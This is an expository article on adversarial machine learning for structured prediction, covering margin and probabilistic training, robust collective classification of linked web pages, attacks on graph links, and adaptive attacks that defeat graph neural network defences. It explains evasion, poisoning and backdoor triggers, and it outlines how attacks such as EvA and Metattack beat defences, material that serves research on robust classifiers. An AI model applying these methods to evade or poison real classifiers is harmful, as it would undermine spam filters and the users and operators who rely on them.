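# Adversarial machine learning for structured prediction: learning reliably when training or test data are corrupted

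## Structured prediction and its adversaries: the basic ideas

Structured prediction is machine learning in which a model predicts many linked labels at once. Examples include assigning a part of speech to every word of a sentence and marking every pixel of a street photograph as road, car or pavement. Adversarial machine learning is the study of models whose input or training data someone alters on purpose, and of ways to build models that keep working when that happens.

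For a long time, structured prediction and adversarial machine learning had little to do with each other. *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Torkamani, 2016) describes the gap in terms of an assumption behind most statistical learning, that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Linked labels violate independence and an adversary changes the distribution, but most methods deal with only one of these problems.

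### Outputs, scores and inference

In a tagged sentence, the input x is a string of words and the output y is a string of tags of the same length. The tags depend on one another because, in English, a noun often follows "the" and a verb hardly ever does. In a labelled network, the input is a set of linked objects, such as web pages, and the output labels each one, for example as spam or non-spam. Linked pages tend to have related labels, so a page's neighbours are evidence about its own label. *Adversarial Structured Output Prediction* (Torkamani, 2014) gives friends in a social network and interacting proteins as further examples. In a segmented image, every pixel gets a class. Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, explained in UIC Today's *Computer scientist honored with NSF CAREER award* that predicting pixels together helps because the area around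 a pixel is informative. Car pixels, for example, lie near road pixels.

Structured prediction differs from ordinary classification in the number of possible outputs. Ten web pages with two possible labels each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint labellings, and a hundred pages have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. For a two-class segmentation of a 500 by 500 pixel image, the number of possible outputs has more than 75,000 digits. A model can't treat each output as a separate class, because any training set would contain only a tiny fraction of them. It has to build the score of a whole output from parts that recur across outputs.

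The standard way to do so is a linear score,

score(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(x, y),

where the feature vector φ(x, y) holds counts about an input and a proposed output taken together, and w holds one learned weight per count. For web pages, Torkamani's dissertation uses counts of how often each word appears on pages with each label, and of how often a link joins pages with given labels. Inference then means finding the output with the highest score:

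ŷ = argmax over y of w·φ(x, y).

In an invented example, two pages are linked. Page A contains a word that adds 3 to the score if A is labeled spam. Page B contains a word that adds 1 if B is labeled non-spam. The link adds 2 if the labels agree.

| Labels of A and B | Word on A | Word on B | Link | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam, spam | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| spam, non-spam | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| non-spam, spam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
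| non-spam, non-spam | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Inference labels both pages spam. Judged by its own word alone, B would have passed as non-spam; the link to A outweighs that word.

With four labellings, a program can try them all. For longer outputs, the difficulty of finding the best labelling depends on how the labels are linked. If each tag in a sentence interacts only with the next, dynamic programming takes about 40,000 steps to find the best of the roughly 10³³ ways to tag 20 words with 45 possible tags. No efficient method is known for arbitrary networks of links. Even a small change to a task can make it much harder. Abstracts in the public archive of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) give the example of matchings, which pair up the objects in successive frames of a video. The best matching is easy to compute for two frames, but the problem is NP-hard for three.

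### Training: margins and probabilities

Training means choosing w so that the highest-scoring output lies close to the correct one. The task loss, the error measure that the user cares about, defines "close". For tags and page labels it is usually the Hamming loss,

Δ(y, ŷ) = the number of positions i at which ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ,

often divided by the length of the output. Hamming loss weighs every position equally, which suits some jobs badly. If pedestrians fill 2% of a street scene, a model that gets everything right except the pedestrians has a Hamming loss of only 2%. Work on image segmentation therefore mostly reports mean intersection over union (mIoU): for each class, the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over the classes.

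A learner can't easily minimise the task loss directly. A small change to w usually leaves the winning output, and therefore the loss, unchanged until a slightly larger change makes another output win and the loss jumps. This gives gradient-based methods no slope to follow, so learners instead minimise a surrogate loss, an easier function that stands in for the task loss.

The structural support vector machine (structural SVM) uses a surrogate based on margins. For one training example it solves

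minimise ½‖w‖² + C·ξ, subject to ξ ≥ max over ỹ of [ w·φ(x, ỹ) − w·φ(x, y) + Δ(y, ỹ) ].

The correct output is y, and ỹ runs over all outputs. The correct output must score higher than each other output by at least that output's task loss, so the required gap is larger for an output with ten wrong labels than for one with a single wrong label. The variable ξ measures the largest shortfall from the required gap, the first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between small weights and a small shortfall. Suppose both pages in the example are spam. The correct labelling scores 5. The labelling with both labels wrong scores 3, which gives the required gap of 2, and the labelling wrong only on B scores 4, which gives the required gap of 1. The shortfall ξ is zero.

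The constraint combines one inequality for every possible output. Cutting-plane algorithms repeatedly find the rival output that most violates the margin, add only that inequality, and solve again. This requires only an efficient search for the worst rival, and because the problem is convex, it has no poor local solutions. The structural SVM doesn't provide a measure of confidence in its predictions.

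A conditional random field (CRF) does supply one. It turns the same scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(w·φ(x, y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ over ỹ of exp(w·φ(x, ỹ)).

Training minimises −log p(y | x), which raises the probability of the correct outputs. In the two-page example, the CRF gives "both spam" a probability of 0.66 and "only A spam" 0.24, so the user can see that the label of B is uncertain. Computing these probabilities requires Z(x), a sum over every output. On a chain, dynamic programming computes this sum as easily as it finds the maximum, but on other structures the sum can be harder to compute than the maximum. For cuts (divisions of a network into two parts) and matchings, one of the NSF abstracts describes structural SVMs as tractable and CRFs as intractable.

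Both methods also use training objectives that are only loosely tied to the task loss. A CRF's objective does not include the task loss, so training gives the same weights whether the user wants few wrong labels overall or good detection of a rare label. The structural SVM's objective includes the task loss only inside an upper bound. It lacks Fisher consistency, which means that the weights that minimise the bound may not minimise the loss, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

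Neural networks have since replaced hand-built features in most applications. Many segmentation networks also drop the joint search. They compute class scores for all pixels from one shared internal representation and pick the highest-scoring class at each pixel, so the labels are linked through the shared computation rather than an explicit link term.

### What an adversary may do

An evasion attack changes the input of a model that is already trained. For example, when search engines began to rank pages by their incoming links, spammers posted links to their own sites on unrelated blogs and message boards. This made the sites look reputable without changing the ranking program. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the learner produces a bad model. The poisoning attacks that Torkamani's dissertation describes targeted ordinary single-label SVMs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour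 introduced by poisoning. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch in an image or an odd phrase in a question.

A threat model specifies what the adversary knows, what it may change and by how much. In the white-box setting the adversary knows the model and its weights, while in the black-box setting it can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Torkamani, who calls these settings "active" and "passive", observes that real adversaries seldom have the weights, though most studies assume that they do. The assumption is reasonable because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same budget, and attackers may learn more about the model over time. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied attackers who have to learn enough about a spam filter to get past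 it, and found efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers. Still, a model that fails in the white-box setting may survive in practice for some time, and white-box results alone aren't enough to determine how long.

The budget limits the change. It may be a number of deleted words, a price for each altered feature, or a maximum shift in the brightness of any pixel. Without a budget the question is empty, since an adversary that can erase the whole input defeats every model. Together, the permitted changes to an input x make up an uncertainty set U(x), and the learner's problem becomes

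minimise over w the max over x′ ∈ U(x) of ℓ(w; x′, y),

where ℓ is the loss. The learner commits to its weights first, and the adversary answers with the most damaging input that its budget allows. This min-max problem treats the contest as zero-sum, which is often too gloomy. A spammer wants spam to get through and gains nothing when the filter mislabels a newspaper, yet the min-max learner may spend accuracy on guarding against both. Torkamani's dissertation also considers a weaker opponent, one who makes many random changes in the hope of a lucky hit. Against that opponent the learner minimises the average loss instead of the maximum.

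### Origins in spam filtering

The game between learner and adversary entered the field through problems with one label per input. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, started from the naive Bayes spam filter, which adds up the evidence of each feature and calls a message spam if the total passes a threshold. The spammer wants to close the gap between the total and the threshold as cheaply as possible:

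minimise the summed cost of the changes, subject to: summed reduction in evidence ≥ gap.

This is a form of the knapsack problem and therefore NP-hard, but dynamic programming on rounded evidence values can solve it to any desired precision. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The filter can use this rule to identify which innocent-looking messages are probably disguised spam. In experiments on spam, it sometimes performed far better than the ordinary filter.

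Dalvi and colleagues stopped after one move by each side because there were, and still are, too many strategies to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own alone. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters, so five features allow more than four billion filters. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose, which they acknowledged is unlikely in practice.

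Two years later came a cleaner min-max formulation. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, let the adversary set up to K features of each input to zero. For a label y of +1 or −1 the usual SVM loss is max(0, 1 − y w·x). The worst deletion removes the K features that do most for the correct answer, so the loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y w·x + s), with s = the sum of the K largest values of y wⱼxⱼ.

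Since s is the result of a maximisation, the learner has to solve a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Linear programming duality replaces the inner maximisation with a minimisation, because s also equals the smallest possible value of K·z + Σⱼ vⱼ, subject to z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼxⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0. The learner can then minimise over its own variables and these new ones together, which is a convex quadratic program that standard software can solve. This program is much larger than an ordinary SVM's, since its number of variables is on the order of the number of examples times the number of features, rather than their sum.

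In a synthetic test, Globerson and Roweis made one of 20 features far more informative than the rest, then deleted it from test inputs with increasing probability. The ordinary SVM's error rose, while the robust classifier's stayed roughly constant. The test suits the robust method, which is designed to handle the deletion of such features.

### What changes when the output has structure

For a single label and fixed weights, finding the worst deletion takes little more than a sort. With a structured output the loss already contains a search over all outputs, and the adversary's problem wraps another search around it:

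max over x′ ∈ U(x) of max over ỹ of [ w·φ(x′, ỹ) − w·φ(x′, y) + Δ(y, ỹ) ].

If an adversary may delete any five of the 1,000 words in a collection of a hundred pages, it has about 8 × 10¹² choices, and each leaves 10³⁰ labellings to consider. These are too many to enumerate, so the learner has to approximate. A local search may miss the worst attack, so the learner trains against too weak an opponent and its reported loss is too low. A relaxation, which allows the adversary fractional changes, errs by making the opponent too strong. The guarantee still holds, but the learner may prepare for attacks that can't occur.

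The links between labels also spread the damage. Suppose the adversary in the two-page example may delete one word, and deletes the spam word on A. The four scores in the table fall from 5, 4, 0 and 3 to 2, 1, 0 and 3, so "both non-spam" wins. Both labels are now wrong, although the adversary did not touch page B, and the structural SVM's loss has risen from 0 to 3. Deleting the word on B instead would not have changed either label. But links can also help the defender. If B had also contained a spam word with weight 3, "both spam" would still have won after the deletion on A, by 5 to 3, and B's evidence would have kept A's label correct. Whether structure makes a predictor more or less fragile is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends on where the evidence is and how much of it the adversary can alter.

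Finally, the min-max formula keeps the correct output y fixed while the input changes. This is reasonable for spam, because a disguised advertisement is still an advertisement, and for faint noise on a photograph, but it often fails for language. Deleting one letter from "They fish" gives "The fish", which turns "fish" from a verb into a noun. A tagger that changes its answer is correct, and training it to keep the old tag would teach it something false. An attack on such a task therefore counts as a success only if a person or procedure has established the correct output for the altered input. The same problem occasionally arises in single-label tasks, but when every word has a label, a small edit has many more chances to change a correct label.

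### Two research programmes

Work specifically on structured outputs grew mainly from two universities, where researchers used "adversary" in different senses. At the University of Oregon, it meant someone who tampers with inputs. Daniel Lowd had worked on reverse engineering classifiers at the University of Washington, where Dalvi and colleagues developed their game, and later supervised Torkamani's doctorate at Oregon, with grants from the US Army Research Office and the NSF. In 2013, Torkamani and Lowd published a robust classifier for linked web pages, which Torkamani calls the first published structured predictor designed directly to withstand manipulation of test data. Torkamani wrote in the 2014 survey that there was still no complete theory of adversarial structured prediction, and that researchers had so far assumed that the adversary had full knowledge of the classifier.

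Ziebart's group at Illinois used the adversary, which need not be a real attacker, to represent what the learner doesn't know. It picks the worst labels that still fit the statistics of the training data. The group was more worried about overconfidence than sabotage. In *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, a Future of Life Institute interview, Ziebart gave the example of an image detector that is trained on daytime images and keeps making confident but wrong predictions at night.

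That concern attracted AI safety funding. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to award them about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at $6.5 million. Ziebart's project concerned covariate shift, in which a model's inputs in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs, and its abstract doesn't mention structured outputs. The institute's publication list for the programme includes a paper from the group, by Rizal Fathony and colleagues, on choosing among several classes.

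The NSF funded the structured work more directly, through a $500,000 CAREER award, which UIC Today describes as the agency's top award for young researchers. Ziebart gives its title as "Adversarial Machine Learning for Structured Prediction" in the university profile *Brian Ziebart*. The papers listed under the award in the NSF archive include work on parse trees, matchings across video frames, and choosing which labels to pay annotators for.

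## Classifying linked web pages when an adversary edits words or links

Collective classification labels a set of linked objects together, using each object's own features and its neighbours' labels. In *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, Torkamani and Lowd (2013) built a learner for this task, designed for an adversary who edits the words on the pages. They combined Globerson and Roweis's feature-deletion game with the associative Markov network, a model of linked labels for which inference is unusually easy.

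### Associative Markov networks

A Markov network scores a joint labelling by adding up terms for single objects and terms for linked objects. It is associative if every link term is at least as high when the labels agree as when they differ. For web pages, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if page i contains word j and 0 if not, and let yᵢₖ be 1 if page i has label k and 0 if not. Then

score(x, y) = Σ wⱼₖ xᵢⱼ yᵢₖ + Σ uₖ yᵢₖ yₗₖ, with uₖ ≥ 0.

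The first sum runs over pages, words and labels, and wⱼₖ is the weight of word j as evidence for label k. The second sum runs over linked pairs of pages (i, l) and over labels, and uₖ is the reward for a link between two pages that both have label k. All pages share the same weights, so the model can label pages and networks that were not in its training data.

With two labels, finding the best labelling is a minimum-cut problem. Suppose two spam pages, A and B, link to each other, and giving them the same label earns 1 point. A contains a word worth 2 points for spam and other evidence worth 1.5 for normal, while B has evidence worth 0.5 for spam. The graph has a node for each page and one for each label. Lines join each page to the label nodes, weighted by the evidence for each label, and a line of weight 1 joins A and B. A cut removes lines until no path connects the spam node to the normal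 node. Each page takes the label of the node on its side of the cut, and the total weight removed equals the evidence and link reward that the labelling gives up. This total is 1.5 if both pages are labelled spam, 2.5 if both are labelled normal, and 3 if the labels differ. Standard algorithms find the cut with the smallest total weight in polynomial time, even in networks with far too many labellings to list. With three or more labels, this exact method no longer applies, and inference is generally approximate.

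Now the adversary deletes A's spam word:

| Labels of A and B | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| spam, spam | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| spam, normal | 2 | 0 |
| normal, spam | 2 | 2 |
| normal, normal | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The classifier now labels both pages as normal. The adversary did not change B, and B's own evidence still points to spam, so a classifier that ignored the link would have labelled B correctly and made one error instead of two.

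### Training against the worst edit

The adversary in Torkamani and Lowd's game may flip up to D binary features, adding or deleting words. The limit D applies to the whole network, so the adversary may make all the changes on a few pages. The learner minimises the structural SVM's worst-case margin shortfall for the correct labelling y, taken over both the edited features x′ and the rival labelling ỹ.

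This shortfall contains two kinds of products of unknowns, x′ᵢⱼ ỹᵢₖ for words and ỹᵢₖ ỹₗₖ for links. The method replaces each with a new variable. For words, zᵢⱼₖ must be no larger than x′ᵢⱼ and no larger than ỹᵢₖ. For links, vᵢₗₖ must be no larger than ỹᵢₖ and no larger than ỹₗₖ. All the weights are non-negative, so the maximisation pushes each new variable up to the smaller of its two limits, and the smaller of two numbers that are 0 or 1 is also their product. (Requiring non-negative weights does little harm, because a word that counts against spam can have a positive weight for normal.)

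The method then relaxes the problem by letting x′ and ỹ take any value between 0 and 1, as long as the label values of each page add up to 1. The adversary's problem becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ wⱼₖ (zᵢⱼₖ − yᵢₖ x′ᵢⱼ) + Σ uₖ (vᵢₗₖ − yᵢₖ yₗₖ) + N − Σ yᵢₖ ỹᵢₖ,

subject to the limits on z and v and to the budget Σ |x′ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| ≤ D. Here N is the number of pages, and the last two terms together are the Hamming loss. The budget is linear too, because each original xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1 and the absolute value is therefore either x′ᵢⱼ or 1 − x′ᵢⱼ.

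The learner merges this program with its own as Globerson and Roweis did, by using linear programming duality to turn the inner maximisation into a minimisation. A program of the form

maximise c·t subject to At ≤ b and t ≥ 0

has the same optimal value as its dual,

minimise b·λ subject to Aᵀλ ≥ c and λ ≥ 0.

In the adversary's program, the weights appear only in c, where they multiply the adversary's variables. In the dual they no longer multiply an unknown, so the learner can choose w, u and λ together by solving one convex quadratic program. The number of constraints in this program grows linearly with the number of pages and links. Torkamani's *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (2013), a longer project report with the same title, gives running times of under a minute on a single processor core for most problems.

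A designer can easily add linear constraints that let the adversary edit only spam pages, give each page its own budget, or set separate budgets for titles and body text. Restricting edits to spam pages partly answers the complaint that min-max learning guards against attacks no spammer would want to make.

### Whether fractional edits matter

The relaxation allows fractional edits, such as deleting half a word, so it might make the adversary stronger than any real one. Torkamani and Lowd's integrality theorem is meant to rule this out. It states that with two labels and non-negative weights, the adversary's linear program has an optimal solution in which every variable is 0 or 1. The learned weights would then be optimal against the real adversary.

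The proof turns the adversary's problem into ordinary inference on a larger network. It first replaces the budget with a penalty per edit, which can be raised until the adversary makes at most D edits. It then shows that no word needs a positive weight for both labels, since the learner can subtract the smaller weight from both without loss. Next, it adds an object with its own label for every possible word on every page. If the word indicates spam, its object is labeled "spam" when the word is present and "normal" when it is absent. If the word indicates normal pages, the labels are reversed. A word now adds to the score when its object and the page have the same label, just as a link does when the pages it connects have the same label.

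The result is a larger associative network, and Ben Taskar and colleagues had already proved in 2004 that allowing fractional values doesn't improve the best objective in such networks. Given any solution with fractional values, we can raise all the fractional spam values by a small amount and lower the matching normal values equally. The objective changes in proportion to the shift, so either this shift or its opposite leaves the objective no worse. We continue in that direction until some value reaches 0 or 1, then repeat with the remaining fractions until every value is 0 or 1.

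This argument works when the adversary incurs a penalty for each edit, but it fails when we return to a fixed budget. For example, suppose a single spam page has two words, each adding 1 to the score for spam, and the adversary can delete one word. After one deletion, "spam" still leads by 1, which is the required margin, so the loss is 0. The linear program can instead delete half of each word and label the page half spam, for a loss of 0.5. This solution is the average of deleting neither word (loss 0) and deleting both (loss 1). No penalty per edit makes deleting exactly one word the unique best choice, because the adversary prefers to delete both words when the penalty is below 0.5 and neither when it is above 0.5.

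The theorem as stated is therefore false. The quadratic program still minimises an upper bound on the real worst-case loss, so it never underestimates that loss, but its weights are guaranteed to be optimal only when the linear program returns whole numbers. That may be common in practice. Torkamani found that the solutions were always whole in the experiments on news articles, although these had four labels and so fell outside the theorem.

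### Experiments on blogs and news articles

Torkamani and Lowd compared their method, CACC, with three of its special cases. Setting the adversary's budget to zero gives the plain associative Markov network (AMN), which uses links but does not account for an adversary. SVMInvar accounts for an adversary but ignores links, and is what remains of CACC when the link weights are zero. Setting both the budget and the link weights to zero gives an ordinary linear SVM.

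They used three datasets:

- Ten synthetic graphs had 100 nodes and 30 binary features each. A node had eight neighbours on average, seven of them from its own class. Half the nodes had mostly neutral words, so a good classifier had to use the links.
- The political blogs came from a collection of 1,490 liberal and conservative blogs from the 2004 US election, with words from four crawls in 2012. The models were tuned on February's words, trained on early May's and tested on late May's.
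- The Reuters news articles covered crude oil, grain, trade and foreign exchange. Each article had links to the two most similar ones, and the test articles were always later than the training articles.

The simulated adversary knew each model's weights and attacked each one separately. Maximising the number of errors is typically NP-hard, so the adversary maximised the margin loss instead, using the linear program above. The experimenters tuned the models on validation data in which the adversary could change up to 0%, 10% or 20% as many features as the data contained, then tested them at budgets from 0% to 25%. The plots of the results in both the project report and Torkamani's dissertation are captioned as accuracy, but their axes show classification error, so lower curves are better.

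CACC had the lowest error at almost every point where this adversary was active. Without an attack, it did about as well as the AMN, and slightly better on the blogs, perhaps because the blogs' vocabulary had changed between training and test. When CACC was prepared for a 20% adversary but none appeared, its error rose by less than one percentage point on the synthetic graphs and on Reuters, and fell slightly on the blogs.

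The plain AMN did better than SVMInvar against weak attacks and worse against strong ones. On the blogs, its error jumped at a certain budget. In one or two of the eight test folds, the adversary had flipped so many blogs that the links began to mislead the model about the rest, as in the two-page example, and it did worse than an SVM that ignores links. The same effect appeared more gradually on the other two datasets.

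Random edits barely hurt any of the four methods, even at the largest budgets. The methods should therefore work well against noise or an unskilled spammer, but testing them with random noise reveals almost nothing about how they would perform under a deliberate attack.

The comparison somewhat favors CACC, which was trained against the same linear program that was then used to attack it. An attack aimed directly at the error rate might have done more damage. The datasets were also small, and none of them contained real web spam, which Torkamani and Lowd left for later work. One useful observation was that the AMN gave a few words very high weights, while CACC kept all its weights within a narrow range. This suggested that a suitable penalty on the weights might give the same protection.

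### Attacks on the links

The adversary in this game can't add links, as comment spammers do, or remove them. Torkamani explained that the method doesn't extend directly to such edits because a word can be evidence for one label, while a link only makes the two pages more likely to share a label, whichever it is. Link edits therefore can't be treated as extra labelled objects, and Torkamani expected the resulting problem to be "almost certainly" non-convex.

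*Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (Zhou and Vorobeychik, 2020) solves the learning problem approximately, as a convex program. In the basic version, the adversary may delete up to D⁻ links. A variable eᵢₗ is 1 if the link between pages i and l stays and 0 if the adversary removes it. Learning is a bi-level program in which the learner chooses weights at the outer level and the adversary chooses deletions and a rival labelling at the inner level. The link reward involves a product of three unknowns, ỹᵢₖ ỹₗₖ eᵢₗ. As before, the method replaces the product with a new variable that can be no larger than any of the factors, lets the unknowns take fractional values, and uses duality to merge the two levels into one convex quadratic program.

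Adding links is harder to model because most pairs of pages have no link, so the adversary has many more options. Zhou and Vorobeychik let the adversary add links only between pages with different labels, since a link between two spam pages would help the classifier. Other linear constraints, such as a limit on how many links one page may gain, can be added to the same program.

Fractional solutions are now unavoidable, so they worked out how much the relaxation can cost. Their rounding scheme draws a random label and a random keep-or-delete decision, applies these to every page and link whose fractional value exceeds a random threshold, and repeats until everything has a value. With K labels, a link survives and both its ends receive label k with probability at least 1/(K + 4) times the fractional value of that combination. From this they derived the bound

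relaxed objective − true optimum ≤ (K + 3)/(K + 4) · C · |E| · ε,

where |E| is the number of links, ε is the largest link weight in the truly optimal model, and C is the usual constant that sets the price of a shortfall. With two labels, the bound is five-sixths of C times the largest reward that all the links together could earn. That is too loose to say much about any particular network. The proof also has a gap, because the rounding keeps to the deletion budget only on average, and the argument ignores draws that exceed it.

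The experiments are stronger evidence for the method. They used two-class versions of Reuters, university web pages (WebKB) and two citation networks (Cora and CiteSeer), each with roughly 850 to 1,200 nodes. Zhou and Vorobeychik tuned the robust AMN against an adversary who changes 10% of the links. The ordinary AMN became less accurate than a linear SVM after the adversary had changed a small share of the links, and its accuracy fell faster when the words carried less information and the model relied more on the links. The robust AMN lost accuracy much more slowly and remained more accurate than the SVM even after large changes, so it still benefited somewhat from the links while they were under attack.

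The researchers also compared the robust AMN with a graph convolutional network (GCN), a kind of graph neural network. Graph neural networks compute a vector for each node by repeatedly mixing in its neighbours' vectors, then use the result to predict the node's label. The researchers used an existing attack on such networks, now usually called Metattack, which changes links before training. It greatly reduced the GCN's accuracy, even with adversarial training, but barely changed the robust AMN's. However, Metattack was designed for graph neural networks, so the results against attacks built for AMNs are fairer evidence of the robust AMN's robustness.

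Without an attack, the ranking of the methods depended on how clean the links were. On Reuters, where about 10% of links join articles on different sides of the two-class split, the robust AMN beat the GCN. When Zhou and Vorobeychik removed most of these misleading links, the GCN improved, so robustness reduced accuracy somewhat on clean networks.

### Do defences for graph neural networks survive attacks designed against them?

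Graph neural networks are now the usual tool for labelling linked objects, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to protect them. Most of these defences, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), clean up the links or learn to give some of them less weight. For example, a defence may discount links between nodes with dissimilar features, because attacks tend to add such links. But an attacker who knows this rule can add links that it doesn't discount.

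An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had been tested against one. Before running any experiments, they picked seven popular defences that covered the main types, and they built an adaptive attack for each. Measured robustness fell by 40% on average. Almost half of the seven did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made no real difference.

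The defence that failed worst was SVD-GCN, which keeps only the broad pattern of the links and discards the fine detail, where an earlier attack's changes had appeared. Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for links that fit the broad pattern and would therefore pass the filter, such as links to nodes that already have many. Changing 2% of the links in the citation network Cora ML reduced the model's accuracy to below 24%. They needed about three days to get a first version of this attack working, compared with half an hour for an attack on a defence that deletes links between nodes with few features in common.

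Stronger attacks have since appeared. Most earlier attacks follow gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change to one link at a time. These estimates can be wrong because a link is either present or absent, and because two changes that each help the attacker can cancel out when made together. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with many random sets of link changes, runs the model on each, keeps the sets that lower accuracy most, and recombines and mutates them. Because the algorithm needs only the model's outputs, it can attack any defence directly without a specially designed gradient.

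EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more, on average, than the best previous attack. On the same citation network, with a budget of 10% of the links at the attacked nodes, it reduced a GCN's accuracy to 42%, compared with 59% for the leading gradient attack. When the attacker also had to avoid adding too many links to any one node, accuracy was 56% under EvA and 64% under the gradient attack.

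The most informative baseline is a neural network that ignores links, because changing links cannot affect it. At a budget of only about 5%, many of the graph networks that Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested, including defended ones, did worse than this baseline. Soft-Median, a defence that replaces the average over a node's neighbours with a kind of median, stayed above it until about 20%. It was also one of only two defences that kept some of their advantage in the 2023 study. A median limits how far a few planted neighbours can shift the result, whatever they look like, which may explain why Soft-Median has remained effective longer than rules for spotting suspicious links.

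*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks. When an attacker could change one link after training on the Cora citation network, the best attack flipped 32% of the targeted nodes in a plain GCN but only 8% in GNNGuard, a defence that filters links by similarity. GNNGuard did well here even though it was not among the two defences, out of seven, that kept an advantage when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked them. The results are compatible because Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence, to model a contest in which neither side knows the other's method. That may be the more relevant test for a website whose filter is secret, at least until someone works out how the filter operates.

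In the benchmark, GNNGuard removed every link from one network whose linked nodes usually have different labels. No link attack could then succeed, but the model had also stopped using the links. A crude attack that picks links using only node features and the number of links per node was the most effective in 19 of 45 tests against defended models. The predicted labels of nodes with many links were hard to change even without a defence, with error rates between 5% and 28%. Most attacks were developed on small, sparse networks, so their published success rates may overstate the danger to large, dense ones when the attacker can change only a few links.

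Attackers are also seldom able to edit every link. Akhondzadeh and colleagues considered a more realistic case, in which someone buys 1,000 accounts in a social network to influence how a classifier labels other users. They simulated this on a citation network of about 170,000 papers. With control of 1,000 random nodes and a 5% budget, EvA reduced accuracy on 1,500 target nodes to 54%, and the older gradient attack reduced it to 55%.

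Recent work on defences gives more attention to adaptive attacks. *GPromptShield* (2026) attributes the failures to defences that rely on hand-picked properties of suspicious links, and suggests detectors that learn from generated attacks as an alternative. *RGDM* (2026) adds synthetic links to a network before training, and includes a test against an attacker who knows this and alters the finished network. With 25% of the links changed, SG-GSR, an existing defence, did 3.9% better on CiteSeer with RGDM than without it. The attacker used Metattack at this later stage, not an attack designed to exploit the defence's weak points. RGDM's developers therefore claim robustness only to the attacks they tried, at that budget, and not a certificate against every attacker who knows the model.

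## Robustness as a penalty on the weights of a structural SVM

The robust model for linked pages had a narrow range of weights, which suggested that a penalty on large weights might replace the simulated adversary. Regularisation adds such a penalty to the training objective, usually to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The structural SVM's objective already includes one, ½‖w‖².

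Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that, for ordinary two-class SVMs, training with a penalty can be the same problem as training against an adversary. The adversary can move the training examples by a total distance of at most c, divided among them as it likes. Moving an example by one unit changes its score by at most ‖w‖, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖. The adversary reaches this maximum by using the whole distance on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. The learner therefore minimises c‖w‖ plus the ordinary SVM loss. If the classifier gets every training example right, the adversary may have to move an example some distance before causing any loss, and c‖w‖ is then only an upper bound on the increase in loss.

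*On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extended this result to structured outputs. Torkamani's dissertation gives the full derivation.

### The adversary's problem

The adversary wants the model to predict an output with the highest possible task loss. It picks an altered input x̃ from an uncertainty set S, and the model answers with its highest-scoring output, so the adversary has to solve one search inside another. Torkamani and Lowd relaxed this problem in two steps. They first let the adversary name any wrong output ỹ that scores at least as high as the correct one, even if a third output scores higher still. They then moved this condition into the objective, so that the adversary maximises the score difference and the task loss together. The learner's problem becomes

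minimise over w: f(w) + max over x̃ ∈ S and ỹ of [ w·φ(x̃, ỹ) − w·φ(x̃, y) + Δ(y, ỹ) ],

where f(w) is an ordinary penalty, such as a multiple of ‖w‖².

An ordinary structural SVM has to choose 1,000 labels for 1,000 web pages. If an adversary can add or remove links, there are also about 1,000,000 possible links to consider, and the effect of each depends on the labels in ỹ. The earlier quadratic program handled a similar search over both labels and edits, but only for word edits in one kind of model.

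### From altered inputs to altered features

The altered input affects the loss only through the difference between two feature vectors. Torkamani and Lowd wrote δ for the change in that difference:

φ(x̃, ỹ) − φ(x̃, y) = φ(x, ỹ) − φ(x, y) + δ.

This equation is exact. Suppose the adversary deletes a word from a spam page that the rival output labels normal. Before the deletion, the feature difference was −1 for "this word on spam pages" and +1 for "this word on normal pages". Afterwards both are 0, so δ is +1 for the first feature and −1 for the second.

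Torkamani and Lowd then approximated the objective. They collected every δ that any permitted input and any rival output can produce, and let the adversary choose δ from this set independently of ỹ. The adversary can still make every real attack, but can also choose pairs of δ and ỹ that no altered input could produce. The maximum over this larger set of pairs is at least as large, so the new objective is an upper bound on the old one.

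The method also needs the set of possible changes to have a simple shape. The main theorem uses the set of all changes δ that satisfy ‖Mδ‖ ≤ 1, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix that determines how far each feature can move. If M is diagonal, for example, an entry of 1/5 lets the corresponding feature change by up to 5.

### Deriving the penalty

The learner now faces the worst-case shortfall

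max over δ and ỹ of [ w·(φ(x, ỹ) − φ(x, y) + δ) + Δ(y, ỹ) ].

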